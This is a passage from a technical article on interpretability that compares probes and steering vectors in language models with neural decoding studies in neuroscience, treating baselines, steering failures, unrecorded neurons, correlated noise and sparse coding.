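$$U=\frac{\text{probe score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

For the Spanish translations, with a ceiling of 1, this is (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 0.94.

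The same calculation changes the interpretation of some other well-known results. A classifier that used who had placed each Othello disc, without computing which discs had since flipped, distinguished black, white and empty squares with 80% accuracy. The linear probe for disc colour scored 74%, below this floor. The probe for the current player's discs scored 99% against a floor of 81%, so it does show that the network represents flips. Another study predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama 2's activations with 94–98% accuracy. Text-only classifiers reached 92–98% on the same conversations, which had been written to reveal those attributes. The result depends on which features are used to calculate the floor, so Garg recommends choosing them before looking at the probe's scores.

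Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used a stronger baseline, static word vectors. These are computed from which words tend to appear together and ignore context, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz represented each name, sentence or story by the average of its word vectors and repeated four published analyses without using a language model. For coordinates and dates, the score is $R^2$, the share of the variance that a probe predicts.

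| What the probe predicts | Averaged word vectors | Published language-model result |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places ($R^2$) | 0.50–0.59 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Year of a historical figure's death ($R^2$) | 0.42–0.57 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Pain, against control sentences (AUROC) | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Twelve emotions in stories (AUROC) | 0.84–0.88 | no direct comparison |

The emotion result is relevant to the vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues computed for Claude. They told the story-writing model never to name the emotion, so that the vectors would reflect the concept rather than the word. But a story about grief contains many other words associated with grief. Even the static vector for the emotion's name, with no stories, gave an AUROC of 0.75–0.80. The original stories were not public, so Barenholtz used a replication that followed the same prompt.

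Averaging the word vectors in a name can't distinguish between people or places that share it. When Barenholtz used one static vector per Wikipedia article, $R^2$ rose to 0.79 for coordinates, matching the language model Pythia 2.8B, and to 0.80 for year of death, close to the 0.82 of Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 was still much better at locating places, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km. Much of its lead in $R^2$ came from putting places in the right country, since knowing only the country gives an $R^2$ of about 0.96. When whole continents were left out of training, every method predicted their coordinates less accurately than guessing the average would.

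These results show that a linear probe's success in predicting a property isn't enough to conclude that the model has a map, a timeline or an emotion concept beyond word associations. They don't show that language models lack such representations. A high baseline score means that the decoding test was too easy, but a vector that passes an easy test may still stand for the concept. The baseline also doesn't test steering, which was part of the original evidence for the pain and emotion vectors, and it can't match every decoding result. For example, "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and its reverse contain the same words, so their averaged word vectors are identical and the baseline can't tell which statement is true.

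### When steering fails

Steering tests whether a vector affects behaviour, which decoding can't do. But the effect is often inconsistent, and some vectors that work on average have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some inputs.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested whether the activations used to compute a vector can predict how reliably it steers. It used difference-of-means vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Reliable steering was predicted by how closely the differences within individual pairs of examples aligned with their average, and by how well the two classes separated along the difference of means, measured by discriminability. Vectors from seven prompt formats pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, and they tended to succeed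 and fail on the same behaviours. The study concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

The alignment measure also depends on how the researcher forms the pairs. When the four noiseless dog photographs are paired by brightness, each pair's difference has a cosine of 1 with the average difference. The mismatched pairs give differences of (1, 5, 4) and (1, −3, −4), which have the same average, but their cosines with it are only 0.65 and −0.28. Poor alignment can therefore come from badly matched examples rather than from the concept. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that good separation, too, has not correlated with steering success in all settings.

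A vector can also detect a concept well but suppress it when added. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such inverted vectors in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They computed a difference of means for each attention head and kept the heads that detected the concept with an AUROC above 0.85 (0.80 for truthfulness). They then steered each head separately at more than 40 strengths. For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, they picked three inverted vectors and three ordinary ones using one set of questions and tested them on another. One wealth-seeking vector in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less. Because they searched for these cases, the 45 inverted vectors show that inversion exists in all 15 combinations, but not how common it is.

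A neuron can be more active when a concept is present, yet increasing its activity alone can make the model less likely to express that concept. Suppose later layers compute 3 × neuron 1 − neuron 2, and a higher result makes the model more likely to mention a dog. A dog raises the activity of both neurons by 1, so the result rises by 2. But steering only neuron 2 by +1 lowers the result by 1. An attention head's output is also one part of a larger computation, and later layers may subtract it.

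Torop and colleagues could often identify inverted vectors without generating any text. They added a vector at one head and checked whether later heads that also detected the concept responded as if the concept were present or absent. The resulting score distinguished inverted from ordinary vectors with an AUROC of 0.91. They then used the score to decide which vectors' signs to reverse in inference-time intervention, a method that steers the heads that best detect a concept. This improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

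Steering can have the intended effect even when the vector may not represent the concept. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied Llama 3.2 1B on logic questions that it almost always answered with "entailment". For example, it accepted that "Alice is married to Bob" implies "Alice is married to Alice". They subtracted the average activation on failures from the average on successes, then added the resulting vector to the model's activations on the kinds of question it got wrong. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0% to 100%. But on questions that the model had answered correctly 99.6% of the time, the same vector lowered accuracy to 40.4%, because the model now often answered "contradiction". Success on the original questions had almost always meant giving that answer, so the vector had captured the answer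 rather than the logic. A good steering test should therefore include cases where the concept calls for the opposite output.

A vector can also mix the intended concept with others. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues cite a happiness vector that also made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. They train a small sparse autoencoder on differences between matched activations to split such a vector into components. Their vector for unsafe replies included components related to rejecting requests, and removing those components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

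### Correct answers or preferred answers

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that many vectors for correctness, safety and social bias really track which answer the model prefers. They define a basin as all the continuations of a text that lead to the same answer, and measure the model's preference for an answer by the total probability of its basin. When a question is easy, a model usually prefers the correct answer, so correctness and preference are hard to tell apart in ordinary data.

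To separate correctness from the model's preference, the researchers trained probes to distinguish correct from wrong answers on two sets of answer pairs. The model strongly preferred the correct answer in the first set and preferred the wrong one in the second. The labels marked correctness in both sets. The researchers then used the probes to choose answers to the same new questions, with two Qwen2.5 models, two Gemma 3 models and three benchmarks. The baseline was to choose the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. In all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the probes trained on the first set did better than the baseline and those trained on the second did worse.

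Other probes were trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which one the model preferred. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, these probes selected the correct answer 78.0% of the time in Qwen2.5 7B, against 50.0% for the baseline. In Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 83.3% and 65.4%.

Steering reversed in the same way. In Gemma 3 4B, the researchers averaged the differences between correct and wrong answers and added the resulting vector. The vector favoured whichever answer the model had already preferred, whether correct or wrong.

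A less radical reading of these results is that the vectors represent what the model believes. Such vectors would behave the same way, because the answer a model prefers is often the one it treats as true. The experiments do count against the vectors representing correctness independently of the model's own view. They don't conflict with the results on negated statements in *The Geometry of Truth*, because the probability of a sentence as text differs from the probability of an answer to a question. Most of the new experiments used fixed lists of answers, and Yu and colleagues tested the steering reversal in only one model.

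### Ablation and patching

Steering can push activations to values they would never reach on ordinary inputs. Ablation instead removes activity that is already there, so a change in behaviour is better evidence that the network was using that activity.

However, the result depends on which vector we ablate. Ablating the dog pattern, (1, 1, 0), completely removes the average effect of a dog, but it also changes the brightness pattern from (0, 1, 1) to (−0.5, 0.5, 1). Any change in behaviour could then come from the altered response to brightness. If we instead ablate the direction of the probe's weights, (9, 5, −4), a dog still shifts the activations by about (−0.03, 0.43, 0.46). If a later layer adds neurons 2 and 3, a dog would still raise their sum by 0.89, compared with 1 before the ablation. Behaviour might therefore change little, and someone could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't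 use the concept.

Activation patching is a more precise test when two inputs differ only in the concept. In a post written at SaferAI, Fabien compared sentences such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is" in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. He took the activations from the second sentence and replaced their component along a candidate gender direction with the one from the first. If the direction carries all the information about gender, the model should then give "pink" the same probability as it does in the "her" sentence. The success rate is the fraction of the gap between the two original probabilities that the patch closes.

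By this measure, the weights of ordinary probes were poor gender directions. It worked much better to choose a direction whose removal would stop linear classifiers from telling the classes apart, and this direction partly carried over to French. But a direction also passes if it carries other things besides gender, so Fabien checked whether patching it disturbed unrelated concepts, such as politics. He later became less confident in his own method, which found directions by optimising them for patching. One reason was that ablating the gender direction did not consistently reduce bias on benchmarks.

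### Several vectors with the same effect

Even a successful steering test can't single out one vector. Suppose later layers compute only the sum of neuron 1 and neuron 2. Adding the dog pattern (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 2, but so does adding (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) or (1, 1, 50). An experimenter who saw only the output could not tell which of these was the dog pattern.

The general argument uses the Jacobian $J$, a table of how much each output changes when each neuron's activity rises slightly. Adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of a vector $v$ changes the outputs by about $\alpha Jv$. If some other vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

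$$J(v+v_0)=Jv+Jv_0=Jv,$$

and $v$ and $v+v_0$ can't be told apart. Any multiple of $v_0$ works as well, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, state this as a formal result.

Measuring more outputs narrows the possibilities. If we could also see neuron 3 as an output, we could rule out (1, 1, 50), though not (2, 0, 0). With a third independent output, only (1, 1, 0) would remain. Language models have tens of thousands of outputs, one for each possible next token, and usually only a few thousand entries in the residual stream. They may not have any direction with exactly zero effect on even one prompt, let alone on every prompt. Experiments are needed to find out how far the argument applies to them.

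Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They added random perpendicular vectors to each steering vector and had classifiers score the replies for the trait. The scores changed by an average of 0.12–0.13 standard deviations, which they count as negligible. They also compared steering vectors computed as a difference of means with ones computed as a principal component. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores they produced differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations.

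This supports the claim that a score for one trait can't single out a vector, but it doesn't show that the vectors have the same effect on everything the model does. In Qwen, a perpendicular vector of equal length changed the next-token scores 85–105% as much as the steering vector did, and in Llama 54–84% as much. The pair with a cosine of −0.54 is also ambiguous. The two vectors might give similar sentiment scores because neither affects sentiment much, and comparing them can't rule this out. The paper's estimate that most directions are inert is weak too, because it rests on how activations varied over 200 prompts. Two hundred activations can vary in at most 199 independent directions, out of 4,096 in Llama, however the model works.

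Gao and colleagues make a related argument about individual inputs. They treat the difference between two activations as a sum of overlapping concept vectors, and show that different sets of concepts can produce the same difference. For example, (1, 2, 1) is the dog pattern plus the brightness pattern, but it is also (1, 0, 1) + (0, 2, 0). Under their assumptions, the part of a steering vector that lies off the ideal direction for an input can help or hinder, and we can't tell which from the difference alone. A vector may therefore work well on average but have an unpredictable effect on a particular input.

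*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that steering can identify a way to control a model's behaviour, but that it takes more evidence to show that the model itself computes with the variable being steered. This ambiguity affects inferences from the model's outputs. Labelled activations, by contrast, determine a unique difference of means for a given population of examples, whether or not the network uses that direction. If some neurons are not recorded, only some entries of that difference can be calculated.

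## How unrecorded neurons change the estimated vector

Recording only some neurons doesn't change their entries in the difference of means, because each entry depends on a single neuron's activity. If we record only neurons 1 and 2 of the three, the difference of means for dogs is (1, 1), which matches the first two entries of the full vector, (1, 1, 0). Using a finite number of photographs still causes sampling error, but recording all three neurons with the same photographs would give the same error in those two entries.

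Missing neurons also leave covariances unchanged, because each covariance involves only two neurons. Let $O$ stand for the recorded (observed) neurons and $U$ for the unrecorded ones. A partial recording gives us $a_O$, the recorded part of the concept's pattern, and $S_{OO}$, the within-class covariance among the recorded neurons. Missing neurons bias neither of these, but they do affect calculations that combine many neurons, such as lengths, cosines and probe weights.

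### The missing entries

The entries for unrecorded neurons are unknown, which is different from zero. To compare a partial vector with a full one, though, we have to put some number there, and zero is the simplest choice. The dot product of the padded vector with the full one is then $|a_O|^2$. Dividing by the two lengths gives

$$\cos = \frac{|a_O|^2}{|a_O|\,|a|} = \frac{|a_O|}{|a|}.$$

If a concept is spread evenly over $N$ neurons and we record $M$ of them, setting the unrecorded entries to zero gives an estimated vector whose cosine similarity with the full vector is $\sqrt{M/N}$. Recording 41 of 4,096 neurons gives a cosine of 0.1, even if all 41 entries are exactly right, because the other 4,055 entries hold 99% of the full vector's squared length.

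More examples can't make up for unrecorded neurons. In the earlier example with 4,096 neurons, 100 examples per class gave an expected cosine of 0.74. The estimate from the recorded neurons has about the same cosine with their part of the true vector, because the concept's squared length and the noise variance both shrink in proportion to the number of neurons. That part of the true vector has a cosine of only 0.1 with the full vector, so the estimate's cosine with the full vector is 0.74 × 0.1, or 0.074. Unlimited examples would raise it only to 0.1.

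When a concept is spread unevenly across neurons, the estimated vector depends on which neurons are missing. Losing neuron 3 does not change the estimated vector, because its entry was already zero. Losing neuron 2 leaves (1, 0, 0), which has a cosine of 0.71 to the full vector. If we record only neuron 3, the difference of means is zero, so we see no sign of the concept even though the network represents it.

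Levina, Priesemann and Zierenberg (2022), in *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data*, distinguish random sampling from windowed sampling, which records every unit within a limited area. A window gives good local detail but may not represent the whole system. Many brain recordings are closer to windows than to random samples, so $\sqrt{M/N}$ is only a rough guide for them. If the neurons that respond to a concept sit close together, a window could contain most of them or none.

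Recording only some neurons can also make two concept vectors look more or less similar than they are. The dog vector from balanced photographs, (1, 1, 0), and the one from mostly sunny photographs, (1, 2, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.87 across all three neurons. Recording only neurons 1 and 2 gives 0.95, and recording only neurons 1 and 3 gives 0.71.

Unrecorded neurons also change corrections for nuisance variation. Removing the brightness direction from the full dog vector gave (1, 0.5, −0.5). With only neurons 1 and 2 recorded, the brightness direction is (0, 1), so removing it leaves (1, 0). Neuron 2 then has zero weight because the recording lacks neuron 3, which distinguished neuron 2's response to dogs from its response to light.

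### Why the probe's weights change

The best probe for the full network solves $Sw = a$. The rows of this equation that belong to recorded neurons are

$$S_{OO}\,w_O + S_{OU}\,w_U = a_O,$$

where $S_{OU}$ holds the covariances between recorded and unrecorded neurons. Multiplying by the inverse of $S_{OO}$ gives

$$\tilde w = S_{OO}^{-1}a_O = w_O + S_{OO}^{-1}S_{OU}\,w_U.$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the best probe for the recorded neurons, and $w_O$ contains the weights the full probe would give those neurons. The last term is the difference between $\tilde w$ and $w_O$.

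In the three-neuron example without neuron 3, $S_{OO}$ has 1 and 5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the probe is (1, 1/5). The formula gives the same answer. When the label is fixed, neuron 3 tends to rise by 4/5 of a unit for each unit that neuron 2 rises. The formula therefore adds 4/5 of neuron 3's weight of −4/9 to neuron 2's weight, which falls from 0.56 to 0.2.

| Neurons recorded | Difference of means | Best probe | Squared discriminability |
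|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0.56, −0.44) | 1.56 |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 0.2) | 1.2 |
| 1 and 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | (1, 0) | (0.56, −0.44) | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A neuron's entry in the difference of means is the same in every recording that includes it, but its probe weight can depend on which other neurons are recorded. Neuron 3 gets a weight of 0 when it is recorded with only neuron 1, and −0.44 when it is recorded with only neuron 2. Neuron 1's weight is always 1, because its activity doesn't vary with that of the other two when the label is fixed.

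Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Suppose an economist predicts wages from years of schooling but has no measure of ability. If ability raises wages and able people stay in school longer, the coefficient on schooling includes part of the effect of ability. In the same way, the refitted probe's weights on the recorded neurons include the part of the unrecorded neurons' contribution that recorded activity can predict. The bias is an error for the economist, who wants the effect of schooling alone. But the refitted probe is still the best linear detector for the recorded neurons, and its weights are misleading only if they are read as the full network's weights.

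Converting the probe back into a pattern removes the discrepancy. When half the photographs show dogs, multiplying (1, 0.2) by the total covariance of neurons 1 and 2 gives (1.3, 1.3), which is proportional to the true entries. Patterns are therefore easier than filters to compare between recordings of different neurons.

Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, give a formula for how much one more neuron adds to the squared discriminability. If the new neuron has variance $v$, covariances $c$ with the neurons already recorded, and a response $a_k$ to the concept, the gain is

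$$\frac{(a_k - c\cdot\tilde w)^2}{v - c^{\top}S_{OO}^{-1}c}.$$

The term $c\cdot\tilde w$ is the response we would predict for the new neuron from the others, given how they vary together when the label is fixed. The denominator is the variance in the new neuron that we can't predict from the others. For neuron 3, the predicted response to a dog is 0.8 and the true response is 0. The unpredictable variance is 5 − 16/5 = 1.8, so the gain is 0.64/1.8, or 0.36, which raises the total from 1.2 to 1.56.

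Neuron 3 is therefore informative because its activity stays the same when the other neurons' activity predicts a rise. If a dog raised it by 0.8, adding the neuron to the recording wouldn't help, even though it would then respond to dogs. Moosavi and colleagues note that this explains why researchers have found neurons in rodents and primates that don't respond to a stimulus but still help to decode it. Dropping unresponsive neurons before fitting a probe can thus make detection worse.

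### Noise that looks like the concept

Brightness and dogs move activity in different directions, so a probe with enough neurons can largely cancel the effect of brightness. But some noise moves activity along the concept's own direction. Suppose a doglike shadow raises neurons 1 and 2 equally, as a faint dog would. No weighting of the neurons can remove the response to the shadow without also removing the response to dogs.

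*Information-limiting correlations* (2014) identified noise of this kind as the only kind that puts a ceiling on the information in a large population of neurons. To see why, add noise of variance $e$ along $a$. Without it, the best probe has some squared discriminability $D$. If we scale the probe as $S^{-1}a$, a change in the concept moves its score by $D$, and the variance of the score is also $D$. The added noise contributes a further $eD^2$ to the variance, so the squared discriminability becomes

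$$\frac{D^2}{D+eD^2}=\frac{D}{1+eD}.$$

If the rest of the noise is independent between neurons, $D$ is $Mq$, where $q$ is the average squared discriminability of one neuron. We then get

$$d'^2=\frac{Mq}{1+eMq},$$

which approaches $1/e$ but never reaches it. With $q$ = 0.01 and $e$ = 0.1, the limit is 10.

| Neurons recorded | Squared discriminability without the shared noise | With it |
|---|---|---|
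| 100 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 |

The two columns hardly differ at 100 neurons, so the limit is hard to detect in a small recording. According to the 2014 paper, this noise is probably very small and hidden by other, harmless shared noise, which makes it hard to measure directly.

*Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* points out that when a large group of neurons gets its input from a much smaller group, it can't contain more information than it receives. Noise in the input passes through the same connections as the signal, so it looks like signal in the larger group's activity.

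Noise along $a$ limits detection and makes neurons partly interchangeable, but it doesn't change the direction of the best probe. If we split the 10,000 neurons in the table into two halves, each half has a squared discriminability of 8.3, against 9.1 for all of them. Each half gives a detector that works almost as well as the full one, but the two detectors share no neurons, so their padded vectors have a cosine of zero. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018) make the general point in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* that such redundancy lets many different sets of weights extract essentially the same information. Good detection from a partial recording is therefore weak evidence about the full vector.

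### Looking for the limit in mouse visual cortex

The main tests come from the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice, where microscopes can film large numbers of neurons made to glow when active. In *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding*, Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues (2020) recorded 1,031 to 2,191 neurons in each of five mice as the mice watched moving stripes tilted 30° left or right of vertical. The squared discriminability of the two tilts levelled off beyond about 1,000 neurons.

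As a control, the researchers shuffled each neuron's responses among trials with the same stimulus. This keeps each neuron's own variability but removes the noise it shares with other neurons. In the shuffled data, squared discriminability rose linearly with the number of neurons. The strongest pattern of shared noise was about ten times larger than any other, but it was nearly perpendicular to the signal, so it barely reduced discriminability. Much weaker noise aligned with the signal accounted for the limit on discriminability.

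Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, looked for the limit with only 273 to 386 neurons at a time. They used the fact that the formula becomes a straight line when both sides are inverted:

$$\frac{1}{d'^2}=\frac{1}{q}\cdot\frac{1}{M}+e.$$

Plotting $1/d'^2$ against $1/M$ and extending the line to $1/M=0$ gives an estimate of $e$. The estimate was significantly above zero in every session, which suggests a limit as more neurons are added. The extrapolation implies that reaching 95% of this limit would take tens of thousands of neurons, far more than the plateau at 1,000 suggests.

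Results from larger recordings conflict with both studies. Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), in *High precision coding in visual cortex*, recorded up to 50,000 neurons in V1 and higher visual areas and could distinguish orientations about a third of a degree apart. They saw no clear sign of a plateau. Marius Pachitariu, one of the researchers, said in a news item from the Janelia research institute that he suspected the other studies differed because they had recorded fewer neurons. He said that more neurons and more stimuli make finer differences measurable.

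Moosavi and colleagues reanalysed recordings from that project, with 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice. They split the noise into its principal components and wrote the squared discriminability as a sum:

$$d'^2=\sum_i \frac{|a|^2\cos^2\theta_i}{\lambda_i},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the noise variance along component $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the angle between that component and the signal $a$. As neurons are added, $|a|^2$ grows in proportion to their number. The variance along the largest noise components grows just as fast, so a signal that lay entirely within those components would stop gaining. Along the small components the variance grows more slowly, and enough of the signal lay there for the sum to keep rising. In one mouse, the fitted law implies that ten times as many neurons would eventually give about 3.3 times the squared discriminability.

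Moosavi and colleagues also explain why earlier studies might have found a limit that wasn't there. Rumyantsev and colleagues had reduced their data to five dimensions before measuring discriminability. When Moosavi and colleagues applied the same method to simulated neurons with no limit, the measured discriminability levelled off anyway. A close fit to the saturating formula doesn't prove there is a limit either, because a curve that keeps rising slowly can look much the same over the range recorded so far.

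This makes a plateau at 1,000 neurons look doubtful as a general property of V1. But the comparison isn't exact, because Rumyantsev and colleagues used two tilts 60° apart, while the reanalysed recordings covered a range of only 4°. The claim of unlimited growth also depends on extending a fitted law beyond the recorded neurons. It concerns noise within V1, and Moosavi and colleagues accept that the information reaching the eye and the number of neurons also set limits. The studies agree that V1 is redundant, so leaving half its neurons unrecorded reduces squared discriminability by less than half. The number of neurons needed for a given task has to be calculated separately.

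### Changing only some of the neurons

Redundancy doesn't help with steering in the same way it helps with detection. Suppose later parts of the network compute a score from the three neurons using the discriminant (1, 5/9, −4/9) as weights. Adding the whole dog pattern, (1, 1, 0), raises the score by 14/9. If we can change only neuron 2 and raise it by 1, as a dog would, the score rises by 5/9, or 36% of the full effect. Raising neuron 1 alone gives 64%. Raising neuron 3 lowers the score, but an experimenter would have no reason to try it, since its entry in the difference of means is zero.

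In general, the share of the effect that we get from the recorded neurons is

$$\frac{w_O\cdot a_O}{w\cdot a}.$$

If a concept is spread evenly over 4,096 neurons, raising 41 of them by their natural amounts gives only 1% of the full effect. In the earlier example, the concept moved each neuron by about 0.16 of a standard deviation, so producing the full effect with 41 neurons would mean moving each of them by about 16 standard deviations. Activity that extreme would probably disrupt the later computation long before it produced the intended behaviour. Scaling the partial vector to the same length as the full one moves each neuron by about 1.6 standard deviations, but achieves only 10% of the effect.

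These figures apply if the other neurons in the layer stay unchanged. The other entries of a residual stream do stay unchanged at the moment of the intervention, but stimulating some neurons in a brain changes the activity of others connected to them, so the total effect could be larger or smaller.

Sadeghi and Becker found that steering worked best with directions near the difference of means, whose entries for the recorded neurons stay the same when other neurons are missing. A probe trained only on the recorded neurons is a riskier choice for steering, because the weight it gives each neuron also depends on which others were recorded.

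### Decoding a concept and using it

Brains, like language models, may not use all the information that a probe can decode from them. Stringer and colleagues found that V1 distinguishes orientations far more finely than mice do in behavioural tests, so much of what a decoder can extract from V1 doesn't seem to guide the animal's behaviour. In *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025) also caution that intermediate results of some other computation can correlate with the variable a researcher decodes.

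Neuroscientists have therefore looked for a closer link to behaviour. They show an animal the same ambiguous stimulus many times and check whether a neuron's activity varies with the animal's choice. The correlation between a neuron's activity and the animal's estimate of the stimulus is its choice correlation. If the brain reads its neurons with weights $w$, the choice correlation of neuron $k$ is

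$$C_k=\frac{(Sw)_k}{\sigma_k\sqrt{w^{\top}Sw}},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the neuron's standard deviation for a fixed stimulus. The covariance $S$ appears in the numerator, so a neuron's choice correlation depends on every neuron that varies with it, recorded or not.

Two possible readouts of the three neurons show how misleading this can be.

| How the network reads its neurons | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
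|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 only | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Discriminant (1, 0.56, −0.44) | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0 |

If the network reads only neuron 2, neuron 3 still has a choice correlation of 0.8, because brightness affects the activity of both neurons. Someone who recorded only neuron 3 could easily conclude that it drives the choice. If the network instead reads all three neurons with the discriminant, neuron 3 affects every decision, but its choice correlation is zero.

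Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues point out that the formula becomes much simpler when the brain reads its neurons optimally. Then $Sw$ is proportional to $a$, and each neuron's choice correlation equals its own discriminability divided by the animal's. For neuron 1 that is 1/1.25, or 0.80, as in the table. Researchers can test this prediction on a single neuron without recording the others or measuring how the neurons vary together.

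They applied the test to 129 neurons in one cortical area, MSTd, and 88 in another, VIP, recorded while monkeys judged whether they were moving to the left or right of straight ahead. Choice correlations were close to the predicted values in MSTd and about twice as large as predicted in VIP. Silencing MSTd with a drug made the monkeys perform worse, but silencing VIP did not, even though VIP's larger-than-predicted correlations suggest that it matters more to the decision.

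Depending on how the two areas share noise, the same results could arise whether the brain gives VIP too little weight or too much, so they don't show that the brain ignores VIP in this task. Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014), in *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, found a similar ambiguity within MSTd. In their simulations, an unusual pattern of choice-related activity could come either from shared noise or from the brain reading only some of the neurons.

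Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*. They recorded local field potentials (voltage fluctuations that reflect the combined activity of many cells) in two visual areas of four monkeys. They then used a drug to stop the nearby neurons from firing. The field potentials continued because they partly reflect input from elsewhere, but the silenced neurons could no longer influence the decision.

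The researchers measured how well the field potentials predicted the monkeys' choices, with a score of 0.5 meaning chance. The score fell from 0.521 to 0.501 for fast fluctuations (70–150 Hz) but barely changed for slower ones (30–70 Hz), going from 0.526 to 0.521. The slower signal therefore predicted the choice without depending on local firing, perhaps because it came from areas that do take part in the decision. The effects were small but consistent across the monkeys.

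In area V4, a linear decoder could also identify the stimulus from the fast fluctuations about as accurately after the drug stopped local neurons from sending signals onward (62%) as before (63%).

Silencing neurons is a stronger test than decoding of whether the brain uses them, but a negative result can mislead. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* reports that the brain compensates for inactivation on two time scales. An animal may therefore perform normally without an area it ordinarily uses, because unrecorded neurons elsewhere have taken over its function.

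## How many neurons are enough

The number of neurons a recording needs depends mostly on how many neurons carry the concept. In a sparse code only a few do, and a small recording will probably miss them all. In a distributed code many neurons carry the concept, so almost any recording includes some of them.

### The chance of missing a concept

Suppose $k$ neurons carry a concept and we record a random fraction $f$ of the network. Each of the $k$ neurons has a chance of $1-f$ of going unrecorded, so the chance of missing all of them is about

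$$(1-f)^k.$$

| Neurons that carry the concept | Chance of missing all, recording 1% | Chance of missing all, recording 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 500 | 0.7% | practically zero |

The formula is an approximation that works well for large networks. In the three-neuron model, neurons 1 and 2 carry the dog concept. If we record one neuron at random, we miss the concept only when we pick neuron 3, which has a probability of 1/3. The formula gives (2/3)², or 0.44, because it doesn't account for the fact that we can't pick the same neuron twice.

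On average, a 1% recording contains 1% of the concept's squared length under either code, but that share varies more when fewer neurons carry the concept. With 500 carriers, the recording almost always includes between one and ten of them. With ten carriers, nine recordings in ten include none, and most of the others include exactly one, which holds a tenth of the squared length. Two laboratories recording from the same region could therefore disagree about whether the region represents the concept. This can happen in practice because some cells in the human brain respond to only a few people or places.

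Recording a few of the neurons that carry a concept doesn't guarantee good detection. Suppose the whole network has a squared discriminability of 5 and the noise is independent between neurons. If 500 neurons share this equally, each contributes 0.01. A recording of 1% of the network is unlikely to miss all 500, but it typically includes only five, which give an AUROC of about 0.56, barely better than guessing. If ten neurons share it instead, each contributes 0.5, and recording just one gives an AUROC of 0.69.

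### Sparse along which axes?

The number $k$ depends on the axes as well as the concept. The dog pattern (1, 1, 0) involves two neurons, but if we replaced the first two axes with (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0), it would become (1.41, 0, 0), which has only one non-zero entry. Any concept that is a direction becomes this sparse if we rotate the axes until one points along it.

In a partial recording, the instrument determines which axes matter. An electrode measures single cells, so the relevant $k$ is the number of cells that carry the concept. Someone who can save a language model's whole activation can choose any axes. Many interpretability researchers have assumed that single neurons are a poor choice and have trained sparse autoencoders to find better axes.

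Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons gave as sparse a description as autoencoder latents did. About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. When a question required finding a city's state and then that state's capital, small sets of neurons encoded the intermediate step, and steering them changed the answer. MLP neurons are natural axes because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Rotating them would therefore change what the model computes, unlike rotating the residual stream.

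Other concepts, such as bigrams (particular pairs of neighbouring tokens), are harder to find in single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared neurons with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate an MLP layer using few active latents. On 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, neurons did at least as well as the transcoder in all eight comparisons, across Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. But the transcoders easily captured bigrams, while no neuron responded to just one bigram, except in Gemma 4 26B A4B, where neurons matched bigrams in 20.1% of cases. That model is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. The paper also cautions that a unit can score well on a classification task without representing the concept, so the classification results don't prove that neurons represent all 113 concepts.

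### Recording as a random projection

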